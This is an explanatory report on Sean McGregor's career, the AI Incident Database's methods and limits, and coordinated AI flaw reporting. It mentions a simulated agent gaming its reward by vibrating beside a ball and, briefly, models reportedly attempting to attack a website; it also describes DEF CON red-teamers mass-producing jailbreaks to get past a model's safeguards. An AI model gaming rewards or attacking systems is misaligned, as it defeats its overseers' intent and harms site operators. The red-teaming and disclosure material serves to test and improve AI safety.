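# Sean McGregor on AI incident databases, flaw disclosure and safety assurance

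## Sean McGregor's career and case for recording AI failures

Sean McGregor is a machine learning safety researcher who founded the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public, edited collection of reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems. It opened in November 2020. He works on recording failures that have already happened, getting people to report flaws before they cause harm, and working out what kind of test or audit could support a claim that a system is safe. The flaw-reporting work includes a 2024 event at the DEF CON hacking conference where organisers paid hackers for showing flaws in a language model. Much of the testing work concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with scoring rules that people use to measure and compare AI systems.

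### Wildfire policy at Oregon State

McGregor came to AI safety from forestry research. His doctorate at Oregon State University, which he defended in 2017, dealt with how US forest managers decide whether to put out a fire started by lightning or let it burn. Putting it out costs money and can make later fires worse, while letting it burn fills the air with smoke but clears undergrowth.

The Oregon State group studied this with a simulator of part of the Deschutes National Forest in eastern Oregon. *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulator that divides the land into about a million cells, each with 13 variables, and models lightning, weather, fire spread, tree growth and timber harvests over a hundred years. Simulating one century could take seven hours.

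They framed the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. It consists of states (here, the condition of the forest when a fire starts), actions (suppress or let burn), the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward, a number rating each step's result. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value is the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest value.

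The best policy then depends on what goes into the reward, and people who live near forests disagree about that. The 2017 paper tried four versions. For timber companies, for a politician who does not pay for firefighting, and for a composite of all interests, the best policy let most fires burn. For home owners, who cared only about clean air and recreation, it suppressed about 80 per cent of them. To save time, the group optimised the policies on a fast approximation of the simulator, built from pieces of earlier runs, and then ran each winning policy at least 50 times on the full simulator. In those full runs, only the home owners' policy clearly beat the alternatives.

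McGregor's main product was MDPvis, an interface in which a user could change these values, ask for a new policy and see the range of futures that followed. It was also a debugging tool for programs of this kind, which fail in ways that are hard to see. In *Facilitating Testing and Debugging of Markov Decision Processes with Interactive Visualization*, McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues (2015) repeat a story from the computer scientist Andrew Ng about a simulated football player that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

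Their own simulator also had problems. In their first sessions with MDPvis, the forestry experts noticed that the largest fires never spread east or south. The smaller fires were oddly shaped too, but rectangular timber harvests had hidden this. The weather changed slightly with the policy when it should have stayed the same, and users could improve on the "optimised" policies by adjusting them by hand. Letting every fire burn did better than suppressing every fire, and the group could not tell whether this was a bug or a sign that real forestry practice was wrong. This was a single case study in which the users were co-authors of the paper, and the paper calls the evidence anecdotal.

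The simulator was meant to help land managers in the US Forest Service, according to *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo* (2017). McGregor recalled being uneasy about that in *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Into AI Safety. He said people would tell him how they meant to use his research, and their plans often did not fit the improvised code underneath. He pictured a manager relying on his assistant and ending up with a charred landscape. He said of the move from the model to real use that "it just felt like it was gonna break". He was speaking eight years later, after making a career of studying such failures, so he may remember the worry as clearer than it was, though the bugs in the 2015 paper make it easy to believe.

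### From XPRIZE to the present posts

Shortly before McGregor defended his dissertation, an internship in Orange County, California, fell through on its first day, and he turned to consulting. He first worked as a technical lead for the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million competition. He audited the safety, ethics and impacts of more than 150 teams there, according to the staff page of the Digital Safety Research Institute, a later employer. He also joined Syntiant, a chip start-up, where he developed neural networks for very low-power processors. XPRIZE's *Sean McGregor*, a staff profile from that period, also lists two working groups at the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies and civil society organisations that included the XPRIZE Foundation.

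The database grew out of that connection. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, dates the start of the work to late 2018. That November, the Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, told a Fortune conference that the organization was building a database of AI failures and hoped to publish it in early 2019, as Shen (2018) reported in *Here’s Why Members of This AI Partnership With Google and Facebook*. Partnership on AI did not announce the launch until 18 November 2020, according to its *AI Incident Database* page. *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, a news item on the launch, reported that the database contained 1,174 articles covering 77 incidents.

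By July 2022 the database had its own non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. In *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*, Schwartz (2022) lists McGregor as founder and editor and Neama Dadkhahnikoo as executive director. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $100,000 to maintain the database.

McGregor had meanwhile left Syntiant and founded a company to test machine learning systems. UL, a safety organisation that dates from 1894 and began as Underwriters Laboratories, bought the company, or at least its intellectual property, by McGregor's account. He became director of advanced testing research at UL's Digital Safety Research Institute, which UL Research Institutes (2022) had launched in February 2022. In February 2024 the institute took over development of the database's code, while the Collaborative kept charge of the data. The Collaborative's board announced the arrangement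 in AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024). While at UL, McGregor also wrote a magazine article against the habit of treating safety as proprietary. UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Director Sean McGregor Writes on Open Digital Safety* summarises the article. He left UL in March 2025.

MIT's *Sean McGregor* profile lists three current posts. He is executive director of the Collaborative, leads a group on benchmarks for AI agents at the industry body MLCommons, and is co-founder and lead research engineer of AVERI, a non-profit that works on third-party audits of leading AI companies. He is also a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose profile of him connects these posts with an interest in making AI risks insurable.

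The About page of the AI Incident Database lists McGregor both as executive director and as an emeritus board member. It says emeritus members "hold no governance position within the organization". He signed a post as executive director on 23 June 2026. The two entries are compatible if "governance" means a seat on the board, because McGregor runs the Collaborative but has no vote on its board, whose voting members are Patrick Hall, Heather Frase and Kristian Hammond. However, the page is not fully up to date, as it still lists him as a director at the UL institute.

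### The argument for a shared record

McGregor (2020) made the case for the database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, a paper for a 2021 conference on applied AI. McGregor begins by arguing that even well-meaning developers fail to imagine what can go wrong once people start using a system. When something does go wrong, the field has no formal way of recording it, so a second company builds a similar system and unknowingly repeats the first company's failure. With a searchable record, the second company could learn of the failure and avoid it while still deciding what to build.

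Catherine Olsson, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall had each already kept a list of AI failures. Anyone looking for a relevant case had to page through links, though, and each list reflected one person's view of what mattered.

The paper describes four kinds of user, including product managers, engineers and researchers. A product manager planning a recommendation system for children would find that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos, and would add content moderation to the requirements. An engineer working on a self-driving car would find that an automated system in China had shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus, and would add such images to the safety tests. Researchers could study a type of incident over time instead of single cases; a search for "policing" already returned 14 incidents.

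In the most detailed example, a risk officer works for a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches the database for "translate" and gets 40 reports, including one about a user who was arrested after software translated their "good morning" post as "attack them". The officer learns from the reports that, as of 2020, no technical fix can rule out such errors, but that a company can reduce the risk, for instance by clearly labeling the text as a machine translation.

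The example illustrates well what a record can do when the model itself cannot be fixed, but it is hypothetical, as are the product manager and the engineer. McGregor does not name a company that searched the database and changed a product, and he could hardly have done so before the launch. The paper's only evidence of demand is a set of early requests to collaborate from large accounting firms, consultancies, law firms and academics.

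A bigger problem is that McGregor asserts, without testing it, that companies repeat mistakes because they do not know about them. Another explanation is that companies often know and ship anyway. McGregor's partial reply is that each incident has its own link, so an employee worried about a product can show the case to colleagues, who then cannot claim ignorance. This helps if the company responds to embarrassment or legal risk. But on the 2025 podcast he himself said that companies have "really great immune systems" for protecting the profit motive, and advised anyone who wants a firm to give up profit for safety to work through public policy. If he is right, a record changes what a company does mainly where safety is also profitable, or where regulators, whom McGregor also wants to reach, read it too.

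### What the database took from aviation and computer security

The paper names two models for the AIID. One is the database that US aviation authorities keep of accidents, in which people die or an aircraft suffers substantial damage, and incidents, in which the risk of an accident rises sharply. A cockpit fire that the crew puts out at once is an incident, but it counts as an accident if it burns them. The AIID uses "incident" for both harm and near harm. Users can filter the aviation records by criteria such as weather, aircraft type and phase of flight, and can search the full text of the investigators' reports. McGregor copied the filters, the full-text search and the practice of recording near misses.

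The other model comes from computer security, where a vulnerability is a software weakness that an attacker can exploit. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, so that software makers, customers and researchers know they are discussing the same one. It held 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. CVE leaves most analysis to others, who use its identifiers when they rate severity or publish research. The AIID likewise numbers each incident, gathers news reports about it under that number, and leaves outside groups to add their own taxonomies, which are sets of labels for searching and counting incidents.

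There was a political reason for this restraint. Companies and non-profits shared control of the Partnership on AI and disagreed about basic questions. In 2018, one of its working groups considered endorsing a Google competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, but could not because members disagreed on whether anyone should improve computer vision of people at all. A database with a single official account of each failure would have led to the same kind of disagreement.

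### How far the aviation analogy carries

McGregor's main example is aviation. The paper reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, citing a personal aviation blog, and credits decades of improvement in safety systems and training. McGregor writes there that air travel is among the safest ways to travel "in part" because the industry keeps examining its own failures. Two posts leave out that qualification. In the launch post, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, McGregor attributes a roughly eightyfold fall to "incident-motivated improvements", and in the June 2026 post he writes that flying became safe because the industry committed itself to learning from every failure. The paper's wording is better because aircraft, training and regulation also changed over those fifty years, so the trend doesn't show how much shared records contributed.

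Aviation also has mandatory reporting and expert investigation, which the AIID lacks. US rules require aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident. Its investigators then determine the technical and human causes, and their report goes into the aviation database with the case. The AIID began with articles from the popular, trade and academic press. A journalist may establish that a translation was wrong and that an arrest followed, but will seldom know why the model produced that output, which the next engineer needs to know.

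McGregor also concedes in the paper that aviation accidents share one well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI anywhere. A fault in one airliner matters to every operator of that type. The 2026 post includes cases involving a companion chatbot and a camera that read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and it is much less clear what the chatbot's makers should learn from the camera's error. On the podcast, McGregor proposes a network of specialised databases run by people who know each field, with the AIID as a catch-all that connects them. This would bring AI closer to the aviation arrangement. In June 2026 he said that the hoped-for network of companies and governments sharing incident data had not formed.

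McGregor's paper, launch post and 2026 post, which looks back over eight years, give no measurement of whether the database has made AI failures recur less often. According to the 2026 post, the Guardian used the database's analysis in a report on deepfake fraud, and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, based its reporting framework partly on the project's work. McGregor also says in the post that the project's output has enabled thousands of people to build safer systems, but he gives no figure for failures avoided. The post would have been the natural place to cite any outside measurement of the database's effect, but he cites none.

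Such a study would be hard to do. It would have to pick one kind of failure, count its repeats, divide by the number of systems in use, and compare developers who consult the database with those who do not. The AIID can supply the repeats that reached the press, but only the developers know how many systems are running and whether anyone checked the database before building them.

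## How the AI Incident Database records failures and what its counts show

A record in the AI Incident Database begins when someone finds a public account of an AI system doing harm, usually a news article, and submits the link through a form on the site. The submitter can also add the title, source, author and dates. In Incident 2, for example, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reprints two of the articles filed under that number. According to one headline, 24 workers went to hospital; according to the other, 54 received treatment.

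An editor then decides whether the event qualifies. An allegation of harm is enough. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that contributors need only give a "plausible argument" that the harm occurred. Many titles in the database therefore contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". The event doesn't count if the editor judges that the harm would have happened without the AI system.

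An accepted report either joins an existing incident or starts a new one with its own number. McGregor wanted several reports per incident, partly because people disagree about what went wrong. In 2020, the entry for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes already had 18 reports, and opinion was split on how much to blame the technology and how much to blame the people involved. More reports also give the site's search more words to match, so an engineer is more likely to find the incident. Editors and outside groups can then add labels.

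When Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) looked at the database's review queue in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, most full reports in it were one or two weeks old, but many submissions with only a link had waited one or two years. They point out that the submissions still waiting may have been the hard ones, so the typical delay was probably shorter.

Editors still match new reports to old incidents by hand. Russo and colleagues tested a program that could help. It uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then ranks all known incidents by how similar their lists are to the new report's. On 475 reports that were not used to train the program, the right incident was among its top three suggestions 98 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for a standard keyword ranking. However, every report in the test belonged to an incident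 already on file, so the test did not measure whether the program can identify new incidents, which editors have to do every day. The group has not yet tried the program in the database's own workflow.

### Incidents, issues and variants

By late 2022 the database had more than 300 incidents, and its queue had filled with reports that did not meet the criteria but still seemed worth keeping. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed three definitions to deal with them:

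- An incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated".
- An issue is an alleged harm by an AI system that has not happened yet, or that nobody has detected.
- A variant is an incident with the same causes as a known incident, similar harms and the same AI systems.

Near harm covers events such as incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights and only circumstances prevented a crash. The distinction between events and risks comes from the CVE system for software weaknesses, in which people can fix a known weakness before an attacker exploits it.

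In their worked example, the database had received at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints, but none described a known misidentification. Under the old rules, editors could only leave the reports in the queue or reject them. Under the new rules, the reports would together be an issue. Editors would open an incident after the first known misidentification and could attach the earlier reports to it. Each later misidentification would be a variant of that incident, because the system, its purpose, the technical fault, the harm and the people harmed would all be the same.

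Whether the example counts as an incident also depends on what the editor counts as harm. One could argue that the cameras already violate Palestinians' privacy and their right not to face discrimination, which would make this an incident even if the software made no error. McGregor and colleagues see a difficulty with this argument. Palestinians may also argue that the soldiers at the checkpoint would go on harming them without the cameras, and the case might then fail the test that the harm depends on the AI system. The new category doesn't settle the question, but it keeps the reports in the database while people debate it.

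To let people cite variants, the paper extends the incident number to NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. The namespace identifies who issued the number. For instance, AIID:74.3 would mean variant 3 of the AI Incident Database's incident 74, and a number without a variant refers to the original incident. In 2022 "AIID" was the only namespace, but the authors expected countries to start their own databases and wanted the numbers to stay unambiguous.

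### Cases that strain the rules

Two years later, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), including McGregor, reviewed more than 750 incidents to find the ones that gave editors trouble. Their paper, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describes four kinds of difficulty, which often overlap.

Some incidents have no clear dates. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care and the accusations left families with severe debts. Editors also had to choose between recording one incident for the whole scandal and one for each family. They chose a single incident, number 101, so anyone plotting incidents by year has to put the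 whole scandal at one point.

Variants were meant to handle failures that happen many times. A translation program or chatbot with millions of users can fail thousands of them in the same way, and no editor could write up each case. Tesla crashes are recorded unevenly. Many have their own incident numbers, but incident 711 is a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. News reports often lack the details an editor would need to tell one crash from another. The number of incidents therefore doesn't measure the number of harmful events, since one incident may involve a single frightened pedestrian or thousands of families.

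Other harms fall on society at large. Incident 348 concerns a report that YouTube's recommendation system showed more videos about election fraud to the users who already doubted the election most. Individual victims are hard to identify, though many people would say that this damaged public life. The editors include such cases, which Paeth and colleagues concede are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

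The last difficulty is missing facts, which the authors expect to remain a problem even if laws compel companies to report. Compulsory reporting would help outside editors, who can't see a model's configuration or learn how many people it affected. But the company may not know what happened either. A customer may have modified the system or connected it to other software, and the logs may not cover the relevant behaviour, or someone may have destroyed them. Causation is even harder to establish, because it requires showing that the harm would not have happened without the AI system, and nobody can rerun the event to check.

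### Two sets of labels

The database hosts two main taxonomies. One, made by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, describes harm. It separates tangible harm, meaning an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. The hospitalization of the 24 workers would be tangible harm, while the offence caused by a racist chatbot would be intangible. CSET's annotators found it difficult to tell whether intangible harm had definitely occurred or merely could have. They also disagreed with one another, even after clearer definitions and examples reduced the disagreement.

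The other taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong, and mark each entry as known or potential. They also save the passage they relied on and their reasoning. For the man arrested over a mistranslated post, an annotator could enter translation as the known goal and list one or two potential causes of the error, and an expert with better information could later change one of them to known. GMF works less well when nothing malfunctioned, as when a deepfake (a synthetic image, video or voice that imitates a real person) works exactly as the fraudster intended.

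In 2024, CSET's labels covered 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents (at most 29 per cent), and GMF's covered 188 (at most 25 per cent). Unless the annotators picked those incidents at random, percentages calculated from them may not hold for the rest.

The gaps follow partly from McGregor's decision to let outside groups supply the taxonomies. Each group could define labels under its own name, so a fairness organisation could tag an incident "Fairness:RacialBias" and a consultancy could tag the same one "Industry:Policing". Users could filter by either, and the schemes would compete for their attention. This was probably the only arrangement that would have got the database launched, given the disagreements within the Partnership on AI, and it lets people with different questions use the same records. But it left the slow work of reading and labelling incidents one by one to whoever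 had the time and money.

### What a rising count can mean

The AI Incident Database is growing fast. According to McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026), it had more than 5,000 reports in January 2026, all annotated by hand. By mid-November, the incident numbers on its home page had reached 1828. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022.

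This rise of 55 per cent in a year may have causes other than AI becoming more harmful. If twice as many people use a system that fails at a constant rate, there will be about twice as many failures. Journalists may also have become more willing to cover such failures, or to mention AI when they cover a fraud. The database's editors may also have reviewed more articles.

The database's own posts show how editing affects its counts. *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular post by lead editor Atherton, covered 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), 108 for the following three months (Atherton, 2026) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, started reading the local press, and worked backwards to see what the international media had missed. He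 warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

The same batch includes an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021 and a failed earthquake alert from February 2023. More than 30 of the new entries are dated 2025, so the total for that year is already higher than the one Stanford published. Stanford HAI notes that the database keeps revising earlier years. Counts for recent years therefore tend to look too low next to those for older years, which editors have had longer to fill in, so the growth could be understated.

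A survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey is a partial check, because it does not depend on the press. The share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The survey left out China and asked businesses only about themselves. They would have no reason to know about most of the scams and political manipulation that made up 52 of the 148 entries in Atherton's summer batch. Harm from AI has probably increased, given how much more people use it, but neither source shows by how much.

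### News as the source

Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed all 962 incidents that were in the database in March 2025, with their 4,743 reports, and set out the main objections to collecting incidents this way. Newspapers prefer surprising and controversial stories, pay more attention to some victims than to others, and tend to miss harms that nobody has yet investigated. Only a tiny part of what they print reaches the database, almost all of it in English and most of it submitted by a few people. Seven incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and the researchers suspect this reflects the interests of a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

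A single energetic submitter often supplies most of the reports on an incident, which undermines McGregor's 2020 proposal to use the number of reports as a measure of public interest. One submitter told researchers that the search for articles ended when new ones stopped adding information or when time ran out.

For engineers, the database's worst gap is technical detail. Richards and colleagues cite four earlier papers with this criticism and accept that the database has fallen short of its aim of helping developers avoid each other's mistakes. They describe one exception, a 2022 study that identified 24 sources of risk in the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, but its author could draw on official investigations, which most incidents never get.

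The database's editors have tried to fill the gap by tagging official responses from the companies involved. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that 97 per cent of these did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or politicians, or a spokesperson's answer to a journalist. Only five were direct statements from a developer or deployer, such as Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay, which began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The companies promised to learn, but did not explain what they had learned or would change.

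GMF's potential causes were another attempt. Richards and colleagues write that no incident had speculative labels from experts, which seems to conflict with the 188 GMF classifications that Paeth and colleagues had counted a year earlier. Richards's team worked from two tables of incidents and reports, so they may not have looked at the taxonomy data.

McGregor and his co-authors acknowledged in their 2022 paper that most reports come from the popular press, and they presented the paper's definitions as preparation for a time when far more reports arrive from other sources. In 2024 they added that aviation and computer security had kept records despite missing facts, and that uncertain claims should be labeled as uncertain. This is a good reason to keep the database going, but a weaker answer to the engineers, because the AIID has no investigators to find the missing facts. In his January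 2026 post, McGregor asked for money for more data sources, automated pipelines and separate databases for particular kinds of incident, which would address coverage more directly.

The sources may be broadening. Of the five latest reports on the home page in mid-November 2026, one came from Taiwan's national news agency. The others came from organisations with first-hand knowledge: a Slovenian medical chamber, a Japanese city, a New York medical school and the research group Epoch AI. Five reports are too few to establish a trend, and first-hand accounts can contain just as little technical detail. The city could not yet explain why its self-driving bus had hit a stone wall, and Epoch AI declined to name the models that had tried to attack its website, because it had not verified which they were.

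Richards and colleagues think the database is more useful for studying how people react to AI failures. In 9.4 per cent of incidents neither the developer nor the deployer is known, and four-fifths of those involve deepfakes. Even so, some of them led to the strongest demands for new laws. Newspapers are quite a good source on such reactions. The articles about fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school, for example, are detailed enough to show what the parents, the school, the police and the legislators each did.

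### Automated collections

Several other projects collect similar material. AIAAIC, which grew out of Charlie Pownall's list, also relies on public reports and human editors. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database and the Database of AI Litigation each cover one field, and the AI Vulnerability Database lists weaknesses in AI systems.

Unlike the AIID, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* relies on software to scan the news in many languages, group articles about the same event, and classify each event as an incident or a hazard, the OECD's term for harm that could plausibly happen. According to Stanford HAI, the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. That average is roughly ten times the AIID's rate for 2025. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

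The OECD monitor's broader criteria also admit reports that an AIID editor would probably reject. In the first days of December, it counted as hazards a warning by Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity and a talk to students about deepfakes by the Greek prime minister. The machine-written justification for the Musk entry describes it as a "speculative risk scenario". No particular system is at fault in either case. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". If they also classify reports as the monitor does, the category will become much looser than the one they designed for cases like the checkpoint cameras.

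Stanford HAI reports that the AIID and the OECD monitor both show a sharp increase. This is some evidence that the AIID's growth isn't only due to its editors adding more reports. But both depend on the news, so a change in what journalists cover could also explain the increase. The OECD also states that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That could mean that AI has become safer relative to its use, or only that newspapers now publish much more business news about AI.

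MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AIID and uses a language model to label every one, which avoids the partial coverage of the volunteer taxonomies. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page lists 13 categories of harm, ten of them based on CSET's, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The scale rates single incidents, so it does not capture harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. MIT warns that because reporting is voluntary, the data is "inevitably subject to some degree of sampling bias", and that users should treat trends as indicative and check them by other means. A better classifier would not remove this bias, because it can only label reports that people have submitted.

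The labels also vary between reviewers. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 − D/C, where D is the average squared distance between the two reviewers' ratings and C is the value of D expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For severity of harm it was 0.31, which is only "fair" on the usual scale.

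Several language models agreed with the experts' final, negotiated ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. MIT concludes that automatic labelling can approach expert reliability. This seems right, but the experts agreed little with each other on severity, so their level of agreement was easier to match there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five of the tracker's taxonomies only after the team had rewritten one set of instructions. The team used the same ten incidents to find the errors and to measure the improvement. It plans a larger study, with some human-reviewed incidents held back for testing.

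## Reporting by hackers, companies and governments

In 2023 the AI Incident Database added two cases in which lawyers filed court papers that cited invented case law. ChatGPT had reportedly made up the citations in incident 541, and Google's Bard in incident 623. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, although nobody had attacked either system. "Vulnerability" is a poor word for such a problem because it implies an attacker. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) prefer "flaw", which doesn't require an attacker and means unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design".

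A flaw in a language model is also harder to prove than a vulnerability in a program. One working attack is usually enough to show a vulnerability, but a language model's answers vary and everyone expects some of them to be bad. Suppose a developer discloses that its model fails on 1 per cent of a certain kind of question. Someone who asks 300 such questions has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), but would learn nothing new from it. To show a flaw, they would need evidence that the model fails more often than its documentation leads people to expect, at least on some recognisable kind of request.

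### The DEF CON exercise

Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2), held at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference in August 2024, was a trial of how outsiders could report such flaws. Its target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers.

Participants tested OLMo against its model card, the document in which a developer states what a model is for, how it performs and where people should not use it. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims that no model could meet, including that OLMo supported all common uses. Participants picked a claim, questioned the model and wrote a report arguing that its answers contradicted the card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not present only the failures. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes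 then judged each report on significance (whether the problem mattered), evidence (whether the data supported it) and consistency (whether the behaviour violated the card). If a report passed, the panel paid a bounty and could amend the card.

Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pool.

Most of the hackers looked for a single prompt that got past the safeguards, as they would have looked for a single flaw in ordinary software. The panel sent most reports back at the first check, most often because they showed only one example of a well-known kind of failure. This discouraged people, so during the first day the panel introduced prizes of $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then found that they could mass-produce single examples. By the end of the day the panel had stopped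 paying $50 for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and paid only for systematic evidence of them.

The paper follows one participant, a security engineer who was frustrated when the panel rejected his single examples, cheered up when it started paying for them, and was frustrated again when it stopped. After several conversations with the panel, he produced broader evidence and left with $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe he needed both the early payments and the later, stricter rule to produce that evidence. They may well be right, but he is one person, and the panel coached him face to face throughout.

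Another participant, with a background in policy research, noticed that a card claiming to cover all common uses could be read as approving legal advice. OLMo gave such advice readily, and some of it was wrong or invented. The panel changed the card to rule out legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues write that this "substantially reduces the likelihood" of responsible users repeating incidents 541 and 623. That seems too strong. The invented citations came from ChatGPT and Bard, whose documentation the event did not change, and a warning in a model card only helps someone who reads the card. The Allen Institute had also already excluded legal advice in another document, which the participants had not seen. The policy researcher found that the two documents disagreed. This is worth fixing, but fixing it would not be enough to prevent a lawyer from filing invented citations.

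### Judging the reports

The panel's members describe each report as a scientific argument and each decision as a small peer review. That is a lot of work with 200 reports in two days, so they did the quickest checks first. In several submissions, a spot check showed that the participant's own data did not support the argument. The members also suggest letting only people with a good record submit reports, as the bounty platform Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients.

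Judging the reports also took expertise. The panel had to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous or an answer about the law was correct. Some outputs were illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. Specialists were on hand at DEF CON and the hackers mostly tested similar things, but a company with millions of users would get much more varied reports. If a company can't judge reports about some use of its model, McGregor and colleagues advise it to consider forbidding that use and training the model to refuse.

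Developers therefore have to choose how to describe a model's uses in its model card. They usually claim that the model is general and then forbid particular uses as they turn out badly, which the paper calls denylisting. They could instead list the uses for which they have evidence and treat everything else as unsupported (allowlisting). McGregor and colleagues expect a mixture to work best. Allowlisting gives customers more information, but it also exposes a problem with defining a flaw as a departure from what the developer intended. Under that definition, a model has fewer flaws if its developer promises less, even if people keep using it exactly as before.

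The panel also learned that it had to judge the whole system, not just the language model. While handling reports, it found that the event's connection between WildGuard and OLMo was more permissive than expected. Participants had not been told how the two were connected, and commercial customers often won't know either.

GRT2 shows that hackers can learn to produce this kind of evidence within two days, given a lot of help. It provides much less evidence of how a company would behave. OLMo is among the most open language models, its developer had invited the criticism, and the organisers and the vendor's staff wrote the account of the event. A company selling a closed model has more reason to dispute a report or leave its documentation vague.

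### Reports that reach every developer

The hackers at DEF CON had permission, a form to fill in and a panel in the room. A researcher who finds a flaw in a commercial model often has none of these. McGregor co-wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* with 33 others, a position paper for the 2025 machine learning conference ICML that proposes ways to provide them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by two of his co-authors (Longpre and Appel, 2025), summarises the proposals, starting with a standard flaw report. The report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy that the behaviour violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, it would also include how often the bad answers appear, which most of the hackers at GRT2 had left out.

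Longpre and Appel's second proposal is that companies promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the published rules for testing. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which researchers may need to do. Many companies also offer only an email address for reports. Longpre and Appel want proper reporting systems that accept anonymous reports, and bounties for more than security problems.

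The third is a coordination centre, which would pass each report to all the developers, hosting services and app makers affected, and publish it after a delay. Flaws often transfer, meaning that one company's model shares them with others, but a researcher who reports a flaw may tell only one company. The delay is needed because publishing a flaw that works on many systems is dangerous until they have all fixed it. The centre would therefore hold a collection of unfixed flaws and would have to be very secure.

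The report form draws on earlier work by the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), among others. AVID lists weaknesses whether or not they have hurt anyone, so an entry could warn a developer before the weakness causes an incident for the AIID to record.

People from Google and Microsoft helped to write the position paper, but that doesn't commit either company to its proposals. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was still arguing in September 2026 that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing unintended model behavior. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues, but that process is internal.

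### Why the network did not form

In his June 2026 note, McGregor asks why companies and governments never built the network of databases he had hoped for. He thinks companies were deterred mostly by the risk of lawsuits. Someone who sues for damages must establish a harm, and a court may order a company to hand over any careful records it keeps of the harm its products do and the causes. He cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits waiting on the outcome.

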